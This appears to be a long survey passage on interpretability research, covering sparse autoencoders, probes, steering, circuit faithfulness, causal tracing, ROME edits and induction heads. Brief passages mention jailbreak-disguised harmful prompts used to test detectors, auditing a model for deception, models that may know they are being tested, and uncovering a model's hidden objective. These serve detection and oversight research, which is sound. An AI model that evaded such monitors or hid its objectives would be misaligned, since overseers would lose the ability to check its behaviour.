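The penalty pushes most of the $z_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Each $d_i$ must have length one, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening the $d_i$ to match. Instead of this penalty, some newer designs keep only the $k$ largest values (TopK) or set everything below a learned threshold to zero (JumpReLU). For the pentagon, the toy network's output formula, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, already has the form of a good encoder.

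The entries have no names and are too numerous for people to read, so a language model usually labels them, much as GPT-4 labeled the neurons of GPT-2 XL. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) describes a common version in which the model also receives texts that barely activate the entry, for contrast.

The method relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its strong form holds that each feature is a single direction and that an activation is a sum of a few such features. Superposition lets a layer store exponentially many features, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the next layer can still read them easily if few are active at once. Anyone hoping for a complete list of features must also assume that a model has one correct set for an SAE to find.

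### What the first dictionaries seemed to promise

Bricken's group found entries for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers. The median entry scored 12 on the 14-point scale, compared with 0 for the median neuron. In May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million entries. One entry was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic held that entry at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in its answers regardless of the question.

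Researchers have since trained SAEs on many other models and confirmed the basic finding that many entries have a recognizable meaning and some influence what a model writes. The comparison with neurons looks less one-sided after the 2026 work on neurons. The larger goal was to list every feature in a model and then use the list to check, for example, that the model never lies. That check would require a "deception" entry to be active whenever the model represents deception, because an auditor would take an inactive entry as evidence that the model was not being deceptive.

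### Detecting a known concept

A common way to detect a concept is to train a linear probe on the raw activations from labelled examples. An SAE probe uses only a few dictionary entries, usually those whose average activity differs most between examples with and without the concept. If the entries represent real concepts, an SAE probe should need fewer examples and be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the data.

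Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a choice of five standard methods improves results on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the test scores. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly.

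The group then tried conditions that should have favoured SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, and corrupted some of the labels. SAE probes still had no advantage on average. On eight tasks where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, SAE probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. One SAE probe meant to detect the phrase "living room" used a dictionary entry about scientific experiments. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recall that early results repeatedly looked good for SAEs until they built a stronger baseline.

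In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a safety task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), then tested the probes on other datasets with jailbreaks not included in the training data. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on this new data, meaning that it almost always scored a harmful prompt higher than a harmless one. A probe built on the best single SAE entry did worse. Probes with five or more entries were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on new ones, the opposite of what the group had predicted.

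Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstructions evidently lost information that a linear probe needed. When Smith and colleagues trained the probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations, in case its original training data had too few, narrowed the gaps but did not close them.

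Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues partly agreed. They had become unsure whether an ideal SAE should outperform plain probes, and thought harmful intent might be a mixture of many concepts in the model. The objection weakens the results as a test of whether dictionary entries are real features, but it doesn't affect the choice of a detector. The claim that dictionaries make better detectors than plain probes does not hold as a general rule. SAE probes can still be good enough for practical use. In October 2025, Goodfire described deploying them at the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal data.

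### Why an entry misses cases it should catch

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, traced some of the misses to the sparsity penalty. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for the word "short", where $s$ and $t$ are perpendicular and have length one. Since "short" starts with S, its activation is $s + t$. Ideally, the dictionary would have separate entries for $s$ and $t$. Both would then have a value of 1 on "short", for a penalty of $2\lambda$. But the SAE can replace $t$ with the combined direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, which reconstructs the activation by itself with a value of $\sqrt{2}$. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty drops to about $1.41\lambda$. The "starts with S" entry then has a value of zero on "short", even though the word starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

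In a toy setting with four known features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. Absorption also appeared in Gemma 2 2B on the task of naming a word's first letter. One entry in a public SAE looked like a good detector of words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short", where an entry for the word itself was active instead. Ablating the "short" entry sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Ablating it had no significant effect if the "starts with S" direction was removed from it first, so the "short" entry was carrying the information that the word starts with S.

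Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. This is a serious problem for safety audits, because a person who reads the examples that activate an entry cannot see the ones where it should be active but isn't. Smith and colleagues were encouraged by a modified design, the Matryoshka SAE, which seemed to reduce absorption substantially.

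### Steering a model

Golden Gate Claude was evidence that dictionary entries could be used to steer a model. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of steering with other methods on two sizes of Gemma 2, using 500 concepts drawn from the published labels of the SAEs' own entries. One simple alternative, the difference in means, averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and adds a multiple of the result to the model's activations. A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

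| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not applicable | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE entry that carries the label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Many of these entries were poor detectors of the concept in their label, and a classifier that counted words did much better. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to search the dictionary for the best detector, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary often contained a useful entry under a different label. The better detectors were no better at steering, which suggests that steering has a separate problem.

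In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov proposed that researchers had been wrong to choose dictionary entries by the texts that activate them, because those texts reveal little about what an entry does to the output. They closed most of the gap to the simple baselines by selecting entries for their influence on the output instead.

The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example from a cross-layer transcoder, a close relative of the SAE. Two entries were active on the word "green" and promoted words for green. When the model had to name the colour of grass, suppressing one entry changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second entry fed into later entries for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

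The Anthropic team also gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking entries and asked it to rank the entries in each group by how likely they were to change a given answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance, when it was given only the texts that activated each entry, which are the usual evidence for an entry's label. Adding the words that each entry promotes and the later entries it connects to improved the score to 0.355, though ten groups is a small sample.

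Dictionaries also tend to split a broad concept such as mathematics into several entries, such as algebra and geometry, so steering with one entry may use only part of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the entries most similar to a trained probe's direction tend to steer about equally well, and that the usual statistical rankings do not identify the best ones.

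Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, relabelled dictionary entries using users' tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. The relabelled entries steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but not as well as prompting. The procedure keeps only the 50 best matches between entries and tags, so it selects concepts that the dictionary handles well, whereas AxBench fixed its concepts in advance. The result therefore supports the claim that dictionary entries can steer a model only for well-chosen entries. Prompting is a hard standard to meet because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is also what a user would otherwise do.

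### Two dictionaries for one model

If a model has one correct list of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries to maximize overall similarity. They counted an entry as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical.

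For Pythia 160M, a small open model, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 entries. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries, they shared only 30%. The share of unmatched entries fell slowly as more dictionaries were added. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in a typical one still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unmatched entries were easy to interpret, so they were not just noise, which means that any single dictionary leaves out features that another would have found.

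Earlier studies had reported more than 90% overlap for GPT-2. They used smaller dictionaries and the older penalty on the sum of the values. Paulo and Belrose also found that this design produced more similar dictionaries across training runs than TopK did. But the similarity fell as dictionaries grew, which makes it less likely that larger dictionaries will give a complete list of features.

Two SAEs could agree on their entries and both be wrong. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested correctness directly on artificial data built from known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may be easier or harder than artificial data. Still, the evidence overturns the belief that an SAE recovers a model's one true list of features. A true list might exist, and another method might find it.

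### Circles and curves

The assumption that each feature is a single direction also has problems. Suppose a model places the days of the week evenly around a circle, with Monday at the rightmost point. Along the horizontal direction, Monday has the value 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62, so their horizontal values don't distinguish them. Identifying the day requires two directions, and moving one day forward is a rotation.

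In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent days and months in circles. By intervening on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They dispute only the part of the linear representation hypothesis that says each feature is a single direction. A circle lies in a plane, and an activation can still be a sum of a few features if some of them are planes instead of lines.

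Researchers at Goodfire went further in 2026 and argued that curved shapes are common. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small model that predicts the next picture of a car in a valley and represents the car's position along a curved string. Moving an activation along the string made the predicted car roll smoothly up or down the hill. When the researchers instead moved it in a straight line between two points on the string, the picture became garbled, and sometimes the car jumped to a different place. This is clear evidence that straight-line steering can fail, although the model is far simpler than a language model.

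An SAE can still approximate a curve with many straight directions, but reading them one at a time doesn't reveal the curve. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The SAE entries that rebuild it all have labels about something other than rhyme, such as words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "Mor" and human evolutionary history.

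Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied how SAEs divide up such shapes, which mathematicians call manifolds. On artificial data, an SAE could give each point on a shape its own entry, or describe the whole shape with a few shared entries that act as coordinates. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* explains that SAEs on real networks fell in between, with each entry covering a region and the regions overlapping. On a temperature curve, for example, one entry is labelled for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Bhalla and colleagues recovered whole shapes from Llama 3.1 8B by grouping entries that tend to be active in related patterns, so the dictionaries had captured much of the geometry, though it was split across entries.

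The single-direction claim holds only for some concepts. The linear probe for harmful intent works well with one direction, but days, months and positions need more than one. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) add in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* that each SAE design assumes concepts have certain shapes and tends to miss those that don't.

### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng and colleagues think most of the negative results are less damaging than they look because they come from detection and steering, where the researcher already knows the concept and can collect examples of it. This gives supervised methods an advantage. An SAE should be more useful when the researcher does not know what to look for.

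Their main example is a study by Rajiv Movva and colleagues of news headlines and how many readers engaged with them. The group trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the entries that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, for instance that headlines about a certain subject attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using standard methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. Absorption matters much less here because once an entry suggests a concept, researchers can label the headlines for it directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE.

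The same approach has turned up facts about language models. Movva and colleagues applied it to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots, and found that raters often preferred toxic responses. *BehaviorBox* (2025), by Tjuatja and Neubig, trains an SAE on words together with the probabilities that different models assign to them, to find where one model outperforms another. It found that the larger of two OLMo 2 models was better at archaic spellings in historical texts. An SAE entry for question marks led Smith and colleagues to discover that only their harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this clue before comparing the probes, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's winning score.

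Anthropic still uses SAEs to study worrying behaviour in its models, such as signs that a model knows it is being tested. But the June 2026 issue of its *Circuits Updates* reports that even a short conversation can produce thousands of active entries, many of them about syntax or particular words. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In one test, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active entries of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top entry of the averaged one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judged the averaged entries to be the better description of a turn 77% of the time. However, they picked out a particular turn from a set of ten with 74% accuracy, compared with 95% for the ordinary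 SAE's entries.

The claim that SAEs help people discover things has held up so far, but researchers have run fewer hard comparisons for this use than for detection and steering. Marks points out that in an exercise where teams had to uncover a model's hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

Marks also expects discovery to provide only about a third of the value of interpretability, and sees more promise in correcting a model when nobody has data that isolates the fault. In 2024 he and his colleagues worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They read through its SAE entries and switched off those related to gender, without needing any examples in which gender did not predict profession. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also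 worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the original demonstration less impressive, but deleting words would not work for a fault that isn't tied to particular words.

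## Intervening inside trained language models: circuits, stored facts and in-context learning

Marks and his colleagues switched off the dictionary entries related to gender inside a model and checked how its behaviour changed. Researchers use the same kind of experiment to find out which parts of a model produce a behaviour. In 2022, such experiments supported three claims that became standard examples in the field: a circuit in GPT-2 small identifies who is receiving something, a model's middle layers store factual knowledge, and "induction heads" account for most learning from the prompt. Later tests confirmed that these parts matter but narrowed the broader conclusions.

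### Two runs of one sentence

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" measures how strongly the model favours the right name. A difference of zero means the two names are equally likely, and each extra unit multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7.

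A researcher can ablate an attention head to find out whether it contributes to this gap. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, but later layers may rely on the head's usual output, so this can cause damage unrelated to names. Mean ablation avoids some of that damage by replacing the output with its average over similar sentences.

Activation patching uses a second run, on a sentence such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice, so there is no right answer. The researcher saves the head's output on this sentence, then runs the original sentence again with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrinks, the head was carrying information that helps distinguish them. Researchers also call this resample ablation. They can also copy in the other direction, from the Mary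 sentence into the Alice sentence, to see which activations bring back the answer "Mary".

To test a whole circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. The faithfulness score is usually

$$\frac{\text{average gap with everything outside the circuit ablated}}{\text{average gap in the full model}}.$$

A score of 100% means that the circuit alone favours the right name as strongly, on average, as the full model does.

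### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied sentences like this one in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads that OpenAI released in 2019. They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". The model favoured the right name in 99.3% of sentences, and its average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

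The group worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly change the gap, then for heads that influence those, and so on. They developed path patching for this, which passes a swapped activation along only one chosen route so that it separates direct effects from indirect ones. They found 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | What it does in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", looks back to the first and records where it was |
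| Previous token | At "went", records that the word before it was "John" |
| Induction | At the second "John", looks back to "went" and so also detects the repetition |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | At the final "to", looks at "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | At the final "to", lowers the logit of the name it looks at |
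| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the name movers are missing |

Together, most of these heads list the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one left. Wang and colleagues replaced every other head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names, and left the MLP layers unchanged. The gap was then 3.10, for a faithfulness score of 87%.

Wang and colleagues already had reasons not to rely on that score. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads scored about as well. When they ablated all the name movers at once, the gap fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They suggested that the model had learned to cope with missing parts because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off. But in 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot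 be the whole explanation.

In a harder test, the group removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. The two still behaved alike when the heads were a random set or all of one type. But when the group deliberately searched for bad cases, it found sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, almost as large as the effect it wanted to explain.

### How much the 87% depends on the method

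*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this kind of research, calls indirect object identification the most-replicated task in circuit discovery, so researchers have examined its circuit unusually closely.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit with small changes to the procedure. Scores were lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and higher when individual connections outside the circuit were ablated instead of whole heads. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' description, which specifies particular connections at particular words, had a median score well above 100%. Some other versions scored below zero, meaning that the circuit favoured the wrong name.

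The score even depends on whether the gaps are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's gap by the full model's. Suppose the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the gaps first gives a score of 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that scores for single sentences varied widely, so the circuit could match the model on average and still be far off on many sentences.

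Their explanation is that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes even the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that work this out. Mean ablation supplies that information, so the circuit doesn't need them. Miller and colleagues confirmed this on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Automatic search methods seemed to miss parts of the true circuit, but they recovered it perfectly once the researchers defined "true" with the same kind of ablation that the search used. The 87% figure is therefore correct only for the particular way it was measured, and no single number describes how faithful the circuit is.

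Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested whether the circuit does as well as the model on individual sentences, whether removing it destroys the ability, and whether all of it is necessary. The circuit failed all three tests. About 20% of its connections could be removed with little effect. But the tests are very strict, and the circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90% of the model, so Wang's group had clearly found something real.

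### Sentences that break the rule

The rule doesn't determine an answer if both names occur twice, as they do when "Mary was happy" is added to the original example just before John gives away the drink. Wang and colleagues had used such sentences to trick GPT-2 small, which then chose the wrong name 23% of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit alone on these sentences. The full model's gap fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72. With a third "Mary", the circuit's gap was more than two and a half times the model's.

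The circuit did better than the full model because the ablation revealed the answer. It cut the heads that detect repetition off from every word except the second "John", which is always the wrong answer in these sentences. In the full model, those heads also receive conflicting information about the repeated "Mary". When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits on the altered sentences, they found all the original heads, with some extra connections. So the heads are more general than the original study showed, but the three-step rule does not fully explain how the model chooses a name.

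The circuit also fails to reproduce most of the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small gets roughly nine in a thousand of the ordinary sentences wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that, under mean ablation, the circuit gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the sentences that the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. Studying the circuit would therefore usually not show why the model had confused two names. Circuits found by automatic methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors, even though the methods searched for circuits that matched all of the model's output.

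Wrong answers tend to win by small margins, so any small disturbance can flip them. But on this task, the circuits still did worse on errors than on right answers with equally small margins. For some larger models answering science questions, the size of the margin explained more of the difference between errors and right answers.

Zhang and colleagues then added heads to Wang's circuit at 63 particular positions. On new sentences, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement with the model on right answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same kind raised the share of reproduced errors to 41% at most. Some of the added heads carry information about the object that John gives away. When the researchers replaced this information with what the heads would carry if the object were a snack, 107 of the 137 newly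 reproduced errors turned back into right answers. The object therefore influences which name the model picks, although it has no role in Wang's rule.

How far the circuit extends to other models is less clear. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked for the same types of head in three models with about a billion active parameters each, and ablated the heads whose attention patterns matched those types. A different type mattered most in each model. In Pythia 1B, ablating previous-token heads cut accuracy by 82 percentage points, while ablating the apparent name movers raised it by 7. The S-inhibition heads mattered most in OLMo 1B, and the name movers mattered most in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model.

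There are reasons for caution. Previous-token heads do such general work that removing them may damage much else. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small favours the right name only 57% of the time, against about 99% in Wang's and Zhang's studies, so something in the setup probably differs. In 2024 Curt Tigges and colleagues had found that Pythia models of many sizes solve this task with much the same algorithm, though individual heads can change during training.

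The claim about this circuit has held up in a narrower form. The heads in GPT-2 small mostly do the jobs that Wang and colleagues described, but they are not the whole mechanism, and other models may combine such heads differently. Other circuits may also reproduce the behaviour, a problem discussed in the section on null models.

### Facts in the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for stored facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL continues with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

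1. Run the model normally and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that it usually loses the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation, and see how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from MLP layers. Meng and colleagues proposed that a middle MLP layer responds to the subject by adding stored information about it to the residual stream, and that attention later carries this information to the end of the sentence. They suspected that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

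To test the idea, they tried to rewrite facts by changing one layer. The last step of an MLP multiplies a list of neuron activations $k$ by a matrix $W$. Meng and colleagues treated $k$ as a key that stands for the subject, and the result $Wk$ as the stored information. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first searched for an output $v$ that makes the model answer "Paris". Then they changed the matrix so that the key retrieves $v$. Leaving out a correction for keys that overlap in ordinary text, the new matrix is

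$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^T}{k^T k}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, and multiplying it by any key perpendicular to $k$ gives the same result as before the edit. This method, ROME, changed 99.8% of the facts in a standard test. Retraining a layer in the usual way changed 99.6%, but Meng and colleagues found that other methods either failed on rephrased questions or also changed other facts.

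Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that causal tracing results barely predicted how well an edit would work, although ROME's success had seemed to confirm that tracing finds where facts are stored. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. In most layers there was almost no correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit, and in the layer that ROME normally uses the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

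Edits worked well at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. This also weakens the original argument, because if an edit works at nearly every layer, its success at one is no evidence that the fact was stored there. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough signal for "Paris" can probably override "Seattle" from many layers. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. On that task, tracing predicted success to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

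In a related claim, Damai Dai and colleagues in 2022 described "knowledge neurons", single neurons in MLP layers that express particular facts, such as that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Jingcheng Niu and colleagues showed that the methods used to edit facts can also change grammar, such as whether a model follows a word with a singular or plural noun. They also found that edited facts often failed to carry over to the reversed statement or to synonyms, though one would expect real knowledge to do so. They concluded that MLP weights store patterns in language, and that calling these patterns knowledge is an oversimplification at best. This view fits Shone and Dunlap's 2026 finding that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are changed.

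Causal tracing still shows that middle MLP layers help recall facts about a subject, so that part of the claim holds in a narrower form. The idea that a successful edit shows where a fact is stored has been overturned.

### Patches that work for the wrong reason

Patching one direction in the activations, instead of a whole head or layer, creates a further risk, which Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda pointed out in 2023. A network with three hidden neurons can show it. For an input $x$, let the neurons' activations be $(x, 0, x)$, and let the output be twice the second neuron plus the third. The output is always $x$, and it comes entirely from the third neuron, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second is always zero.

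Now patch the diagonal direction between the first two neurons, using activations from another input $x'$. This adds $(x'-x)/2$ to each of them. The second neuron counts double, so the output becomes

$$2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'.$$

The patch changes the output exactly as replacing the input would, although neither of the neurons it changes affects the output in normal use. Patching either neuron alone would have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found real examples of this in the indirect object task and in factual recall. They also linked the effect to edits like ROME's, which could help explain why those edits work in layers where tracing does not find the fact.

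Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad. When a network spreads information over many neurons, even a sensible explanation can involve a part that doesn't affect the output, and Makelov's criterion would reject it. They also attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. Nobody disputes the arithmetic in the three-neuron case, but how often such patches mislead in real models remains contested. Either way, a successful patch is stronger evidence if the direction also varies with the information in normal use and affects the output by its normal route.

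### Induction heads and learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern or a task from its input text, without any change to its weights. Its simplest form is copying. For example, after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", a model can predict "ley" because "ley" followed "Durs" earlier.

Two attention heads in different layers are enough to complete a repeated name such as "Dursley". At the first "ley", a previous-token head adds information to the residual stream that the preceding token was "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, an induction head uses that information to attend to "ley" and raise its logit. Researchers at Anthropic described this mechanism in small transformers in 2021. The next year, Catherine Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too.

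Olsson and colleagues (2022) measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this measure improved abruptly, and induction heads formed at the same time. When the researchers changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. Ablating the heads in small models removed most of the in-context learning. For large models, the researchers acknowledged that their evidence was mostly correlational.

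In 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues found another candidate mechanism by studying prompts that contain examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites. A few attention heads produce a combined output, the "function vector", that represents the task. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples can make the model give the opposite of a new word. A pure copying mechanism could not do that, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

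In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 language models. Ablating function vector heads damaged a model's ability to learn tasks from examples much more than ablating induction heads did, especially in the larger models. Some heads were of both kinds, and ablating only the induction heads that were not also function vector heads made little difference. Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads during training. They suggest that induction helps a model to learn the more powerful function vector mechanism, which would explain why the early jump matters even if induction heads later matter less.

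The two groups measured different things. One measured how much better models predict later tokens than earlier ones, which depends partly on repeated names and phrases, for which copying is ideal. Yin and Steinhardt tested whether models could infer a task. The claim that induction heads exist has held up. When Shi and colleagues tested circuits, one for induction in a small transformer was the only one from a trained model to pass two of the three strict tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still uses induction heads as a recurring case study. The claim that they are the main mechanism of in-context learning has been narrowed to small models and to tasks that are close to copying.

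### Attribution graphs

Wang's group needed many separate experiments to explain how a model handles one kind of sentence. In March 2025 Anthropic published a faster method. It produces an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the model's computation on a single prompt. The method relies on a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder takes the input to an MLP layer and uses a small number of active features to predict the outputs of that layer and all later MLP layers.

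The researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add back the transcoder's errors, so that the output for this prompt exactly matches the original model's. With all this fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, and the researchers can calculate each contribution. They then remove the weak ones and draw the rest as a graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

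Anthropic listed several limits of its graphs. They do not explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens, so they would leave out much of what matters in the indirect object circuit. The transcoder's errors appear as unexplained nodes. The graphs also describe the substitute model, which may reach the same answer as the original model by a different method. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples were successes.

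A fair way to check a new method is to try it on a known mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* does this with attribution graphs, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 small has to continue with a later year. Michael Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones. This is a favourable case for attribution graphs because MLP layers perform most of the computation.

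Goodfire trained a transcoder with about 590,000 features and drew the graph for that sentence. This took much less manual work than the original study to find the influential features. Many of them did favour larger numbers, but the match was only partial. The top feature for one answer promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year was, so it could favour 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another feature had an effect only when the starting year was 11, which looks more like a memorized case than a comparison. Others favoured even numbers or multiples of five, and one of the more influential features favoured small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

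Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many, so some of the odd features might disappear with more data. The technique for measuring a feature's effect also came from work on ordinary neurons and may not suit transcoders. Or the transcoder may break a general comparison into many special cases, because it is trained to use few features at a time. Goodfire's experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It supports using attribution graphs to find relevant features quickly, but does not establish whether the graphs show the steps the original model takes.

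## Null models and sanity checks: when a method finds structure that is not there

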